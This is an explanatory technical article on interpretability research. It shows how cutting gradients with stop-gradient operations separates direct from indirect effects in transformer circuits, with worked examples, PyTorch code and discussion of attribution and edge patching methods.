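# Separating direct from indirect effects in transformer circuits by cutting gradients

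## What are direct and indirect effects inside a transformer?

Circuit analysis is the part of interpretability research that tries to find which components of a neural network produce a given behaviour and how those components connect. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A component early in a transformer can affect the output directly, when what it computes reaches the final prediction unchanged, and indirectly, by changing what later components compute. Gradients are the usual way to measure influence with little compute, but they add the direct and indirect effects together. One way to separate the two is to block the gradient at selected components.

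### The residual stream

A transformer language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the last position's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

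Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that later circuit work has widely adopted. No layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back, so that the vector at each position is a running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. They named this sum the residual stream. For a vector h entering a layer, the two steps are:

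h_mid = h + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

The attention heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream, so an analyst can treat each head as a separate contributor. A vector stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

Because the unembedding is a linear map, it distributes over this sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, accordingly write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. (This sets aside layer normalization, a rescaling step that becomes linear only if the analyst holds its scale constant.) It would be easy to read a component's term in that sum as its whole contribution. A model with a single layer is enough to show the mistake. Let e be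 the embedding, a the output of the attention part and U the unembedding matrix. Then

logits = aU + MLP(a + e)U + eU

and a occurs twice. In the first term it goes straight to the logits. In the second it goes into the MLP, whose output then goes to the logits.

Each additional attention or MLP layer doubles the number of routes, because a route can either pass through the layer or bypass it. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use for this kind of work, has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Those 24 layers give 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, routes from the embedding to the logits, even counting all the heads in a layer as one component and ignoring movement between token positions.

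### The model as a graph

Researchers describe the model as a computation graph so they can specify routes precisely. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines the nodes as the model's components, with an edge from one node to another if the output of the first is a direct input to the second. The residual stream makes this graph dense. For example, a head in the second layer has an edge to components in the tenth, because its output is still part of the sum they receive.

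The analyst chooses what counts as a node, such as a whole layer, a head, or a single neuron (one unit inside an MLP). The same component at two token positions usually counts as two nodes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Heads and neurons have a further drawback as units, which is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often substitute learned features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few vectors out of a large dictionary:

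h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The vᵢ are fixed directions, one per feature. The fᵢ are the features' activations, most of them zero on any given input, and b is a constant. The error term ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and including it makes the equation exact. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained such autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70M. Even with 64 times as many features as the vectors have dimensions, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The paper made every feature and every error term a node of the graph, so that the parts the autoencoders missed stayed visible in the circuits.

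A transcoder looks similar but has a different job. An autoencoder redescribes a vector, while a transcoder imitates a computation: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), output = W₂z + b₂

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and z holds the feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W₁), which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W₂), which the feature adds to the output in proportion. Training rewards a close match to the real MLP and penalizes large activations, so that only a few features are active at once.

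### Activation patching

The basic experiment on such a graph is activation patching. It needs two prompts and a metric m, a single number computed from the model's output. Marks and colleagues use the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", with log P(are) − log P(is) as the metric. The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt and stores the activation of some node n. The experimenter then runs the model on the first, clean prompt, but replaces the activation at n with the stored one. The model computes everything after n from the replaced value. If the metric rises a lot, the node matters to the choice of verb.

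In the notation of the statistician and computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(n ← v) means forcing n to the value v regardless of what would normally determine it. With x for the clean prompt and x′ for the other, the result of the experiment is

m(x | do(n ← n(x′))) − m(x)

Some experimenters instead use zero or an average over many prompts as the replacement value, though Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros may put the model into states it never enters on real text.

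### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching measures how much a node matters, but not through which paths it acts. The same problem arose much earlier in medicine. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the change in the disease when patients take the drug and use aspirin as they normally would. The direct effect is the change when patients take the drug but each takes only as much aspirin as they would have without it. The indirect effect is the change when patients don't take the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have with it. Aspirin is a mediator here, meaning a variable through which the cause acts.

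Pearl calls the second and third quantities the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. He took the natural direct effect from Robins and Greenland's 1992 work in epidemiology. They called it the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). For a controlled direct effect, the experimenter fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everyone, instead of the value it would have had without the treatment.

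The definitions carry over to a transformer, with node n in place of the drug and a chosen set of later nodes in place of the aspirin. Node n has activation a in the clean run and a′ when patched. The chosen later nodes have activations z in the clean run and z′ when n is changed to a′. Every other later node recomputes its activation from its current inputs.

| Effect | Node n | Chosen later nodes | Change in the metric |
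|---|---|---|---|
| Total | patched | recompute | m(a′, z′) − m(a, z) |
| Direct | patched | stay at clean values | m(a′, z) − m(a, z) |
| Indirect | clean | take the values they had under the patch | m(a, z′) − m(a, z) |

The direct effect is hard to measure in patients, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the drug. But with a network, the experimenter can run the same input again under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

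Some nodes have no direct effect. The prediction comes from the residual stream at the last token position, and only attention moves information between positions. An MLP neuron at an earlier position can therefore affect the output only through a later attention head. When all later nodes are held at their clean values, the neuron's direct effect is zero by construction.

Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects don't, in general, add up to the total effect. In one of his examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only together with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for this patient. Treatment without aspirin fails, so the direct effect is zero, and aspirin without treatment fails, so the indirect effect is zero. The patient still recovers when treated, so the total effect comes entirely from the interaction between treatment and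 aspirin. The total always equals the direct effect plus a remainder, m(a′, z′) − m(a′, z), which measures the mediators' contribution with the node already patched. In a linear system, this remainder equals the natural indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total.

Although transformers are nonlinear, direct and indirect effects add exactly (normalization aside) if the chosen set contains every later node and the metric is linear in the final residual stream, as a difference between two logits is. The final stream is then the sum of a, the later nodes' outputs and terms that haven't changed. If some later nodes are outside the set, they compute nonlinear functions of both a and z, so an interaction can appear, and its size has to be measured. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 with single components as mediators. They found that the total effect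 was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them given how nonlinear the model is.

Pearl also covers finer divisions than direct versus indirect effects. For a path-specific effect, the analyst picks a set of edges to carry changed values, while every other edge carries its value from the reference run. For example, an analyst can measure the influence that passes only through three particular heads.

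### Two uses of "indirect effect"

Much of the interpretability literature uses "indirect effect" for a different quantity. Marks and colleagues define a node's indirect effect as the full change in the metric when they patch that node, which is the formula for activation patching given above. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), defines it the same way but with the subtraction in the opposite order.

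The usage goes back to Vig and colleagues, and it is correct because they treat an edit to the prompt as the cause. For example, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raises the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to about 13.1. The mediator is a single neuron or head. To measure the edit's indirect effect through a head, they keep the original prompt and set the head to the value it would take under the edited one, which is called activation patching. The head's influence counts as indirect because the head mediates the effect of the input, whatever happens to its output afterwards.

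When we ask how one component influences the output, that component is the cause and the components after it are the mediators. From here on, an "indirect" effect is one that passes through later components, so what Marks and colleagues call an indirect effect is a total effect. For example, a head in the last layer that promotes the right answer through the unembedding, and affects no other component, may have a large indirect effect by their definition but none by this one.

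### Attribution patching

Activation patching costs one run of the model per node, which is hopeless for billions of nodes. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate from calculus. Take the metric as a function g of the activation of one node, with the clean prompt fixed and everything after the node free to recompute. The total effect of the patch is g(a′) − g(a). A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

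g(a′) = g(a) + ∇g(a) · (a′ − a) + higher-order terms

and dropping the higher-order terms leaves

total effect ≈ ∇g(a) · (a′ − a)

which is the gradient of the metric at the node times the change in activation. If the patch sets the node to zero, a′ is zero and the estimate becomes −∇g(a) · a.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every node in the graph. The forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the other prompt, give a and a′ for every node. The backward pass, which starts from the metric on the clean run, gives the gradient at every node. Each node's score then takes one dot product.

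The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly between a and a′, and gets worse as the change becomes less linear. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most of their features and error terms, but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Their model was small enough that they could improve the estimate by combining gradients from ten points along the line between the two activations. Kramár and colleagues instead use the estimates to rank nodes, then measure the highest-ranking ones again with real patches.

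### What an ordinary gradient mixes together

Even a perfectly accurate score of this kind estimates the total effect. The single-layer model shows why. Let the metric be w · (a + e + MLP(a + e)), where w is the direction in the residual stream that the metric measures, say the difference between the unembedding vectors of "are" and "is". Differentiating with respect to a gives

∇m = w + Jᵀw

where J is the Jacobian of the MLP, the matrix of its local derivatives at the input a + e. The term w is the direct route and Jᵀw is the route through the MLP. Backpropagation hands the analyst only their sum. In a deeper model the chain rule produces one product of local derivatives for every route from the node to the output, and the backward pass adds these up as it goes, so that no single route's share ever appears on its own.

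A score near zero can therefore come from a node that has no effect, or from one whose direct and indirect effects are both large but opposite in sign. A high score can come from a head that writes the answer into the residual stream, or from one that activates a later component that writes it. Ordinary activation patching has the same limitation because it lets everything downstream recompute. Path patching can measure the routes separately by restricting a patch to chosen edges, but it requires many more runs. A stop-gradient at the MLP does the equivalent in the backward pass by removing the indirect term Jᵀw and leaving the direct term w.

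## How does a cut gradient isolate a direct effect?

A stop-gradient changes how a program differentiates a computation but not the computation itself. Machine-learning libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation. During the forward pass, the library records every operation and its inputs. The backward pass works through this record in reverse, multiplying by each operation's local derivative. If several later operations used the same value, the library adds the derivatives from each of them. This sum combines a node's direct and indirect effects.

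### What detach does

PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* takes a tensor (an array of numbers) and returns a new one with the same values but no connection to the record of operations that produced it. The new tensor never requires a gradient, so the backward pass stops there. In JAX, a similar library, the operation is called stop_gradient. It returns its input unchanged, but differentiation treats the result as a constant. For example, at x = 3, the function x² has the value 9 and the derivative 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the derivative is 0. If the function is written as x · x and only one factor is detached, the derivative is 3.

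Some stop-gradients don't change the computed gradient. For example, JAX's softmax subtracts the largest input from every input, with a stop-gradient on that maximum for efficiency. Subtracting the same number from every input doesn't change a softmax, so the derivative through the maximum is zero. A cut in circuit analysis, however, removes nonzero derivatives, so the result is no longer the gradient of the model's metric. We need to work out which function it is the gradient of.

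### A network with three parts

In a small example, node a writes the value 1 to a residual stream that holds a single number. Component B reads a and adds −0.8a. Component C reads the stream after B, which is a + B, and adds half of it. B contributes −0.8 and C contributes 0.1, so the output y = a + B + C is 0.3.

The following code runs the network with different components cut.

```python
import torch

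def run(a, cut=""):
    B = -0.8 * a
    if "B" in cut:
        B = B.detach()
    h = a + B              # the residual stream after B
    C = 0.5 * h
    if "C" in cut:
        C = C.detach()
    return h + C

a = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)
for cut in ["", "B", "C", "BC"]:
    y = run(a, cut)
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(y, a)
    print(cut, y.item(), grad.item())
```

Detaching never changes a forward value, so the output is 0.3 in all four runs, apart from rounding. The gradients are 0.3, 1.5, 0.2 and 1.

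There are four routes from a to y, and multiplying the slopes along each route gives its share of the gradient:

- straight to the output: 1
- through B only: −0.8
- through C only: 0.5
- through B and then C: −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4

These add up to 0.3. Cutting B removes the two routes that pass through it, −0.8 and −0.4, and leaves 1.5. Cutting C as well leaves only the direct route, with a gradient of 1. Node a looks minor by its ordinary gradient, but its direct effect is more than three times as large. The ordinary gradient is small because the routes through B cancel most of the 1.5 from the other routes.

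### The gradient as a sum over paths

The same bookkeeping works for a transformer of any depth. Let r₀ be the residual stream just after node n has added its output, with the vectors for all token positions stacked into one. Number the later layers 1 to K, and let Fₖ be the function that layer k computes. Each layer adds its result to the stream:

rₖ = rₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(rₖ₋₁)

Differentiating one such step gives I + Jₖ. The identity matrix I comes from the stream, which passes the old value along unchanged, and Jₖ is the Jacobian of the layer at its clean input. If wᵀ is the metric's gradient at the end of the stream, written as a row, the chain rule gives

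gradient at n = wᵀ (I + J_K) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

With two later layers, multiplying out the brackets gives

wᵀ + wᵀJ₁ + wᵀJ₂ + wᵀJ₂J₁

These terms correspond to the four routes in the example, in the same order. In general, every bracket offers a choice between I (bypass the layer) and Jₖ (go through it), so there is one term for every subset of the later layers. Kramár and colleagues write the result in this form:

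∂m/∂n = Σₛ (∂m/∂n)ₛ

where s ranges over all subsets of the layers after n, and the empty subset is the direct path.

A cut at layer k turns the bracket I + Jₖ into I. Every term that contains Jₖ disappears, and the other terms are unchanged. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, the sum now runs only over the half of the subsets that exclude layer k, so one cut leaves about 8.4 million of the 16.8 million routes through GPT-2 small. The number of deleted paths is a poor measure of how much influence is lost, though. Kramár and colleagues note that most nodes' effects are roughly independent of most layers. Cutting a layer that a node hardly affects will hardly change the node's score.

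Detaching does not change the forward pass, so each remaining Jacobian is still evaluated at the clean activations and the surviving terms keep their values. Setting a layer's output to zero would also block the paths through it, but it would change the inputs to later layers and therefore their Jacobians, so the remaining paths would no longer be measured at the clean activations.

The same derivation works for cutting only part of a layer, such as one attention head. Each head adds its own output to the residual stream, so the attention layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per head. Expanding this sum splits each path through the layer into one path per head, and detaching one head's output deletes only the paths through that head. The same is true of neurons in an MLP or features in a transcoder, as long as their contributions add up to the layer's output.

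### Why cutting a component amounts to holding it still

The function whose gradient we get after cutting B is the metric with B held at its clean value. Suppose an experimenter changes node n to some value a′ and overwrites B's output with the output from the clean run. In do-notation, the metric is then

g(a′) = m(x | do(n ← a′), do(B ← B(x)))

The stored value B(x) does not depend on a′, so the derivative of g at the clean activation contains only the routes that avoid B. These are the same routes that remain after detaching B. Kramár and colleagues point out this equivalence for whole layers, where zeroing the gradient at a layer has the same result as patching the layer's clean output back in.

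The two derivatives are equal, with no approximation involved. An approximation enters only when the analyst multiplies the derivative by the change in activation to predict the result of a real patch:

m(a′, z) − m(a, z) ≈ (cut gradient) · (a′ − a)

Here z is the set of clean values of the components that the analyst cut. The left side is Pearl's natural direct effect, with those components as the mediators. So attribution patching with cuts estimates a direct effect, with the same kind of error as ordinary attribution patching. The linear example has no such error. Changing a from 1 to 0 while keeping B at −0.8 changes C to −0.4 and y to −1.2. The output falls by 1.5, as the cut gradient predicts.

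A detached component keeps its value from the run on which the analyst takes the gradient. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean run. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda instead takes it on a corrupted prompt, one with a key detail altered, and estimates the effect of inserting activations from the original prompt. Cuts in that setup would hold components at their values on the corrupted prompt. When later components are nonlinear, the two choices of run can give different direct effects for the same pair of prompts.

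### How much to cut

The gradient estimates the total effect when nothing is cut and the strict direct effect when every later component is cut. In circuit analysis, the analyst usually cuts only the non-candidates, so the gradient measures the influence that travels along the direct route or through chains made up entirely of candidates. In the example network, the gradient is 1.5 if C is a candidate and B isn't, and 0.2 if B is a candidate and C isn't.

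The strict direct effect on the logits hardly needs a gradient. When every bracket in the product has become I, only wᵀ remains, and the score is w · (a′ − a). For a patch to zero, this is the negative of direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component's term in the residual sum adds to a logit. Both again ignore layer normalization. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) criticizes direct logit attribution for leaving out the effects that pass through later layers, which makes its scores for early layers hard to interpret. Kramár and colleagues likewise point out that the direct effect can't locate nodes that contribute only by feeding the components that produce the output.

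Strict direct scores are convenient because they add up. In the example, the direct contributions are 1 from a, −0.8 from B and 0.1 from C, which sum to the output, 0.3. Ordinary scores, which multiply each value by its uncut gradient, don't. They are 0.3 for a, −1.2 for B and 0.1 for C, which sum to −0.8, because the influence that a exerts through B counts towards both a's score and B's. Nanda warns that the scores of heads can be added together within a layer but not across layers.

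Cutting the gradient everywhere except at the source is more useful when the target is an internal component than when it is the logits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces and measures how strongly one piece influences another. It takes the derivative of the target piece's activation with respect to the source's, and stops the gradient at every piece except the source.

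We can also subtract a cut gradient from the uncut one to find how much influence passes through the cut component. In the example, 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 passes through B, and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 passes through C. These amounts overlap because both include the route through B and then C, which contributes −0.4. Adding them to the direct effect of 1 therefore gives −0.1 instead of the total of 0.3.

### When a component is nonlinear

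So far every estimate has been exact because the example network is linear. Suppose B now adds −0.8 · max(0, a − 0.5). It contributes nothing until a exceeds 0.5, and then has the old slope of −0.8. At a = 1, B contributes −0.4, C contributes 0.3, and y is 0.9. The slopes at this point are the same as before, so all four gradients are unchanged.

Patching a from 1 to 0 reduces B, C and the output to zero. The true total effect is −0.9, but the uncut gradient predicts −0.3 because it extends B's slope of −0.8 to a = 0. That would raise B's contribution by 0.8, but the contribution rises by only 0.4 because B stops responding at a = 0.5. This accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 error. C passes on half of that 0.4, which accounts for the other 0.2.

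The table compares each estimate with a real patch in which the cut components stay at their clean values.

| Components cut | Gradient at a = 1 | Estimated change in y | True change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| B and C | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The estimates are exact whenever B is cut, because B is the only nonlinear part of the network. Cutting C alone leaves an error of 0.4, the part that reaches the output directly from B. So a cut removes approximation error only where it removes the nonlinearity that causes it. Cutting fifty MLPs doesn't remove error from an attention head that is still in the candidate set.

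An exact direct effect isn't a better estimate of the total effect. The estimate with B cut, −1.5, is exactly the direct effect, but it differs from the total effect, −0.9, by 0.6. The uncut estimate happens to have the same error.

The metric can also be nonlinear, and cutting gradients at components doesn't remove that nonlinearity. Suppose the metric is y² instead of y. With B and C held at their clean values, changing a from 1 to 0 takes y from 0.9 to −0.1, so y² falls by 0.8. The gradient with both components cut predicts a fall of 1.8. Researchers often use log probabilities as the metric, as Kramár and colleagues do, and these are nonlinear in the final logits. Kramár and colleagues note that a difference between two logits, which is linear in the final logits, might suit attribution patching better.

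The estimate also depends on the starting point. If we begin at a = 0 and patch in the value 1, B is in its flat region, where its slope is zero. The uncut gradient is then 1.5, which gives an estimated rise of 1.5, but the true rise is 0.9. The same two runs therefore give an estimate that is too small in one direction and too large in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scores, which they call local measures because the values depend on the particular input. They mention saturated attention, where the softmax is so flat that its gradient is close to zero, as a known case in which local scores misrepresent the wider behaviour. Nanda found the linear approximation decent for small activations such as a head's output and poor for large ones such as a whole residual stream, and cutting gradients does not reduce the size of a patch.

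Detaching can also change a slope without closing the route. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) does this for activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside an MLP. Writing sg for stop-gradient, it replaces g(a) with

a · sg(g(a)/a)

The forward value is still g(a), but the derivative is now g(a)/a. This is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve, whereas an ordinary gradient uses the slope of the curve at that point. For the curved version of B, with g(a) = max(0, a − 0.5), the ratio at a = 1 is 0.5. B's slope becomes −0.4 and the uncut gradient becomes 0.9, so the estimate for a patch to zero is −0.9, which is correct.

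The correction works here because the patch ends at zero, where g is also zero. If we patch a from 1 to 0.5 instead, the true change in y is −0.15. The ordinary gradient gives this value exactly because the network is linear over this range, but the modified gradient gives −0.45. A replaced slope is accurate for some patches but not others, so the analyst has to know which kind the experiment uses.

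### Where the detach has to go

The code above detaches B before adding it to a. It would be a mistake to detach the sum:

```python
h = (a + B).detach()     # wrong: also blocks the direct route
```

This treats the whole residual stream as a constant at that point, including the part that came straight from a, so all four routes disappear. It turns I + Jₖ into zero, whereas the correct cut turns it into I. Kramár and colleagues therefore set the gradient to zero on what a layer adds to the stream, at all token positions, and don't cut the stream itself.

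The mistake is easy to notice in the example because PyTorch raises an error when asked to differentiate an output that has no connection to any input. In a full model, the weights of later layers may still require gradients, so `backward()` can finish normally and leave the earlier nodes with no gradient. An analyst could misread this as evidence that those nodes have no effect.

Detaching the component's output also disconnects the component from everything after it. In the code, a detached B still contributes to y, but the gradient of y with respect to the original B is gone, so B can't be scored in the same pass. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by exempting the source from the cuts. Kramár and colleagues correct for it in GradDrop, a method that cuts each of the L layers in turn and averages the scores. A node's score is zero when its own layer is cut, so they divide the sum by L −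 1 instead of L.

Another solution is to detach the copy of the stream that the component reads:

```python
C = 0.5 * h.detach()     # C reads a constant
return h + C             # the stream itself stays connected
```

For node a, detaching C's input gives the same gradient as detaching C's output, but C's output stays connected to y, so one backward pass can score C along with the nodes before it. The detached copy of h must go only to C. If the programmer writes `h = h.detach()` on its own line and then adds C's output to h, this also blocks the direct route.

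A detached tensor in PyTorch shares memory with the original. If an analyst detaches an activation to save its clean value, and later code overwrites the original in place, the saved value changes too. Copying the activation with `detach().clone()` avoids this.

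## How are direct connections between two internal components scored?

The previous section used cuts to measure influence on the output. To draw the connections between a circuit's components, an analyst also has to know how strongly one internal node affects another. An ordinary gradient mixes direct and indirect influence here too. In the example network, a affects C directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing B, which C also reads. Only the direct influence belongs to the edge from a to C.

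### The effect of an edge

Kramár and colleagues define the effect of an edge from an upstream node n₁ to a downstream node n₂ using two interventions. Z is the set of all heads and MLPs between the two nodes.

1. On the clean prompt, set n₁ to its value on the other prompt, hold everything in Z at its clean value, and record the value that n₂ takes.
2. Return n₁ to its clean value, force n₂ to the recorded value, and let everything after n₂ recompute.

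The edge effect is the change in the metric after the second step. In do-notation, with n₂* for the recorded value:

n₂* = n₂(x | do(n₁ ← n₁(x′)), do(Z ← Z(x)))

edge effect = m(x | do(n₂ ← n₂*)) − m(x)

Z leaves out the residual stream, which has to carry the change from n₁ to n₂. The attention and MLP parts of a layer count as separate steps, so if n₂ is an MLP, Z includes the heads in n₂'s layer.

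For the edge from a to C in the example network, suppose the patch changes a from 1 to 0. With B held at −0.8, C receives −0.8 and outputs −0.4. We then restore a to 1 and fix C at −0.4. The network's output falls from 0.3 to 1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the edge effect is −0.5. If we had recomputed B in the first step, C would have received 0 and output 0, and the effect would have been −0.1.

The edge effect counts only the direct path from n₁ to n₂, but it counts every path from n₂ to the output. For the edge from a to B, the patch sets B to 0, which raises the output from 0.3 to 1.5. B contributes 0.8 of this 1.2 increase directly and 0.4 through C. A large edge effect therefore means that n₁ directly changes n₂ and that n₂ affects the output, possibly through other components.

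### Edge attribution patching

Measuring these effects exactly takes at least one run of the model per edge, and a model has many more edges than nodes. An earlier method called ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) tested edges with real patches and removed the ones that made little difference. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the patches with a gradient estimate, which they call edge attribution patching. For an edge from u to v, the score is

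score(u → v) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

Here u(x) is the vector that u adds to the residual stream on prompt x. As with nodes, two forward passes and one backward pass supply all the changes and gradients, and scoring each edge then takes one dot product. Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the k highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

The formula contains no stop-gradient, although it's meant to exclude the components between u and v. This works because v's input is a sum:

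input of v = embedding + the outputs of all earlier components

The input to v is a sum that includes u, so if u changes and the other terms stay fixed, the input changes by the same amount. Its derivative with respect to u is therefore the identity, which the analyst can write in by hand. The backward pass only has to run from the metric to v's input, so there are no gradients to cut in the layers between u and v.

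However, v's input must be a separate variable. In the code from the previous section, the tensor `h` is what C reads, but it also continues to the output. The gradient at `h` is 1.5, which includes the stream's own route to the output as well as the route through C. PyTorch's `clone()` makes a copy that stays connected to the original, so we can give each component its own copy to read:

```python
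a = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)
a_B = a.clone()          # the copy that B reads
B = -0.8 * a_B
h = a + B
h_C = h.clone()          # the copy that C reads
C = 0.5 * h_C
y = h + C
print(torch.autograd.grad(y, [a, a_B, h, h_C]))
```

Apart from rounding, the gradients are 0.3, −1.2, 1.5 and 0.5. The last, 0.5, is the gradient at C's input alone. Multiplying it by the change in a gives −0.5, which equals the exact edge effect. The table lists the scores of all six edges for a second run in which a, B and C are all zero.

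| Edge | Change upstream | Gradient at downstream input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → B | −1 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| a → C | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| a → output | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B → C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B → output | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C → output | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |

The scores of the three edges that leave a add up to −0.3, which is a's ordinary attribution score. This holds in general because the gradient at a node's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs that receive it. Edge scores therefore split a node's score according to where its output goes next, and they can show large opposing effects that offset each other in the node's score. For this reason, and because GradDrop requires extra computation, Kramár and colleagues leave it out of the edge method they recommend.

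Edge scores have the same problems as other linear estimates. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between the estimates and the measured effects of patching (R² = 0.27). The metric also needs a nonzero gradient on the clean run. This rules out using KL divergence to measure how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the clean ones. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run, so its gradients there are zero and every edge would score zero.

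Kramár and colleagues suggest a partial correction for edges that end at an MLP. The analyst estimates how much the input to the MLP's activation function changes, recomputes the function at the new input instead of extrapolating from its slope, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For the nonlinear version of B from the previous section, the edge from a to B has an uncorrected score of 1.2 when a changes from 1 to 0. But B's output changes by only 0.4, and multiplying this by the gradient of 1.5 at B's output gives 0.6, the exact edge effect. The correction adds almost no compute if the nodes are single neurons, but a lot if a whole MLP layer is one node.

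The dot products can also take a lot of computation, since their number grows with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár and colleagues calculate that on Pythia 2.8B, they take more computation than all the vectors that go into them, even with a single node per MLP layer. Edges between neurons need less computation if the analyst holds the scale in layer normalization fixed. The product of one neuron's output weights and another's input weights is then the same at every token, so multiplying the weight matrices once is enough for the whole prompt. But in a 32-layer model whose MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream, storing the resulting products would take 31 times as much space as the MLP weights.

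### Separate inputs for queries, keys and values

An attention head reads the residual stream in three ways. It computes a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at every position it may attend to. A softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into attention weights. The head then sums the values using these weights and applies a linear map to produce its output.

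An earlier component can influence an attention head by changing where the head attends, through the query or a key, or what it copies, through a value. If the head's input is one variable, its gradient is the sum of all three influences. Giving the query, key and value their own copies of the residual stream separates these influences, so the edge from an earlier head to a later one becomes three edges. One backward pass still supplies all the gradients.

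Kramár and colleagues explain that a query, key or value affects the rest of the model only through its own head's output. Edges between layers must therefore leave one head at its output and enter another at a query, key or value. Inside a head, a query connects to the output at its own position, and a key or value connects to the outputs at all positions that can attend to it.

The linear estimate is less reliable for edges into queries and keys because the softmax comes immediately afterwards. A correction similar to the one for MLPs recomputes the softmax with the changed query or key, then uses the gradient at the attention weights. On short prompts, this multiplies the compute needed to score these edges by about half the number of tokens.

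Edge attribution patching is still in use, often with gradients averaged over several points between the two runs. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) averages over ten points. Both runs used the same text, but in one the researchers added a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes the model towards some behaviour, to the residual stream. They scored every edge from the steered layer onwards. The number of edges ranged from 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B to 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. To find out how the vector acted, they counted how many of the highest-scoring edges entered queries, keys, values, MLPs and the unembedding. This count required treating each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

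### Subtracting the routes in between

Marks and colleagues published a different way of scoring edges in 2024. Their graph divides the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs into autoencoder features at every layer. A change therefore can't travel along the stream past several layers without passing through nodes. Edges run from the stream's features to the attention and MLP features of the next layer, from these to the stream's features after that layer, and directly from the stream's features at one layer to those at the next.

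For an edge that enters or leaves an attention or MLP feature, the score multiplies three things:

score(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u(x′) − u(x))

The first factor is the metric's gradient at the downstream node d, and the second is the derivative of d with respect to the upstream node u. For an edge between two stream features, this derivative contains too much. It includes routes through the layer's attention and MLP, which other edges already represent. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract a product of derivatives for every intermediate node k:

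score(u → d) = ∇_d m · (∇_u d − Σₖ ∇ₖd · ∇ᵤk) · (u(x′) − u(x))

Each product is the influence of u on k times the influence of k on d. The shorter edges need many of the same derivatives, so the subtraction can reuse them.

We can test this on the example network by treating a as a feature of the stream before a layer, B as the layer's attention, C as its MLP and y as the stream afterwards. The direct slope from a to y should be 1, which is what we get by cutting B and C. With ordinary derivatives, in which everything in between recomputes, the subtraction gives:

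- total slope from a to y: 0.3
- through B: −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2
- through C: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- direct slope: 0.3 − (−1.2 + 0.1) = 1.4

B's slope to the output includes the route through C, and C's slope with respect to a includes the route through B, so both products contain the route through B and then C. The total contains this route's value of −0.4 once, but the formula subtracts it twice, which gives an error of 0.4. The error grows with more nodes in a row because the formula subtracts a route once for each intermediate node on it. For example, it subtracts a route through three intermediate nodes three times, although the total contains that route only once.

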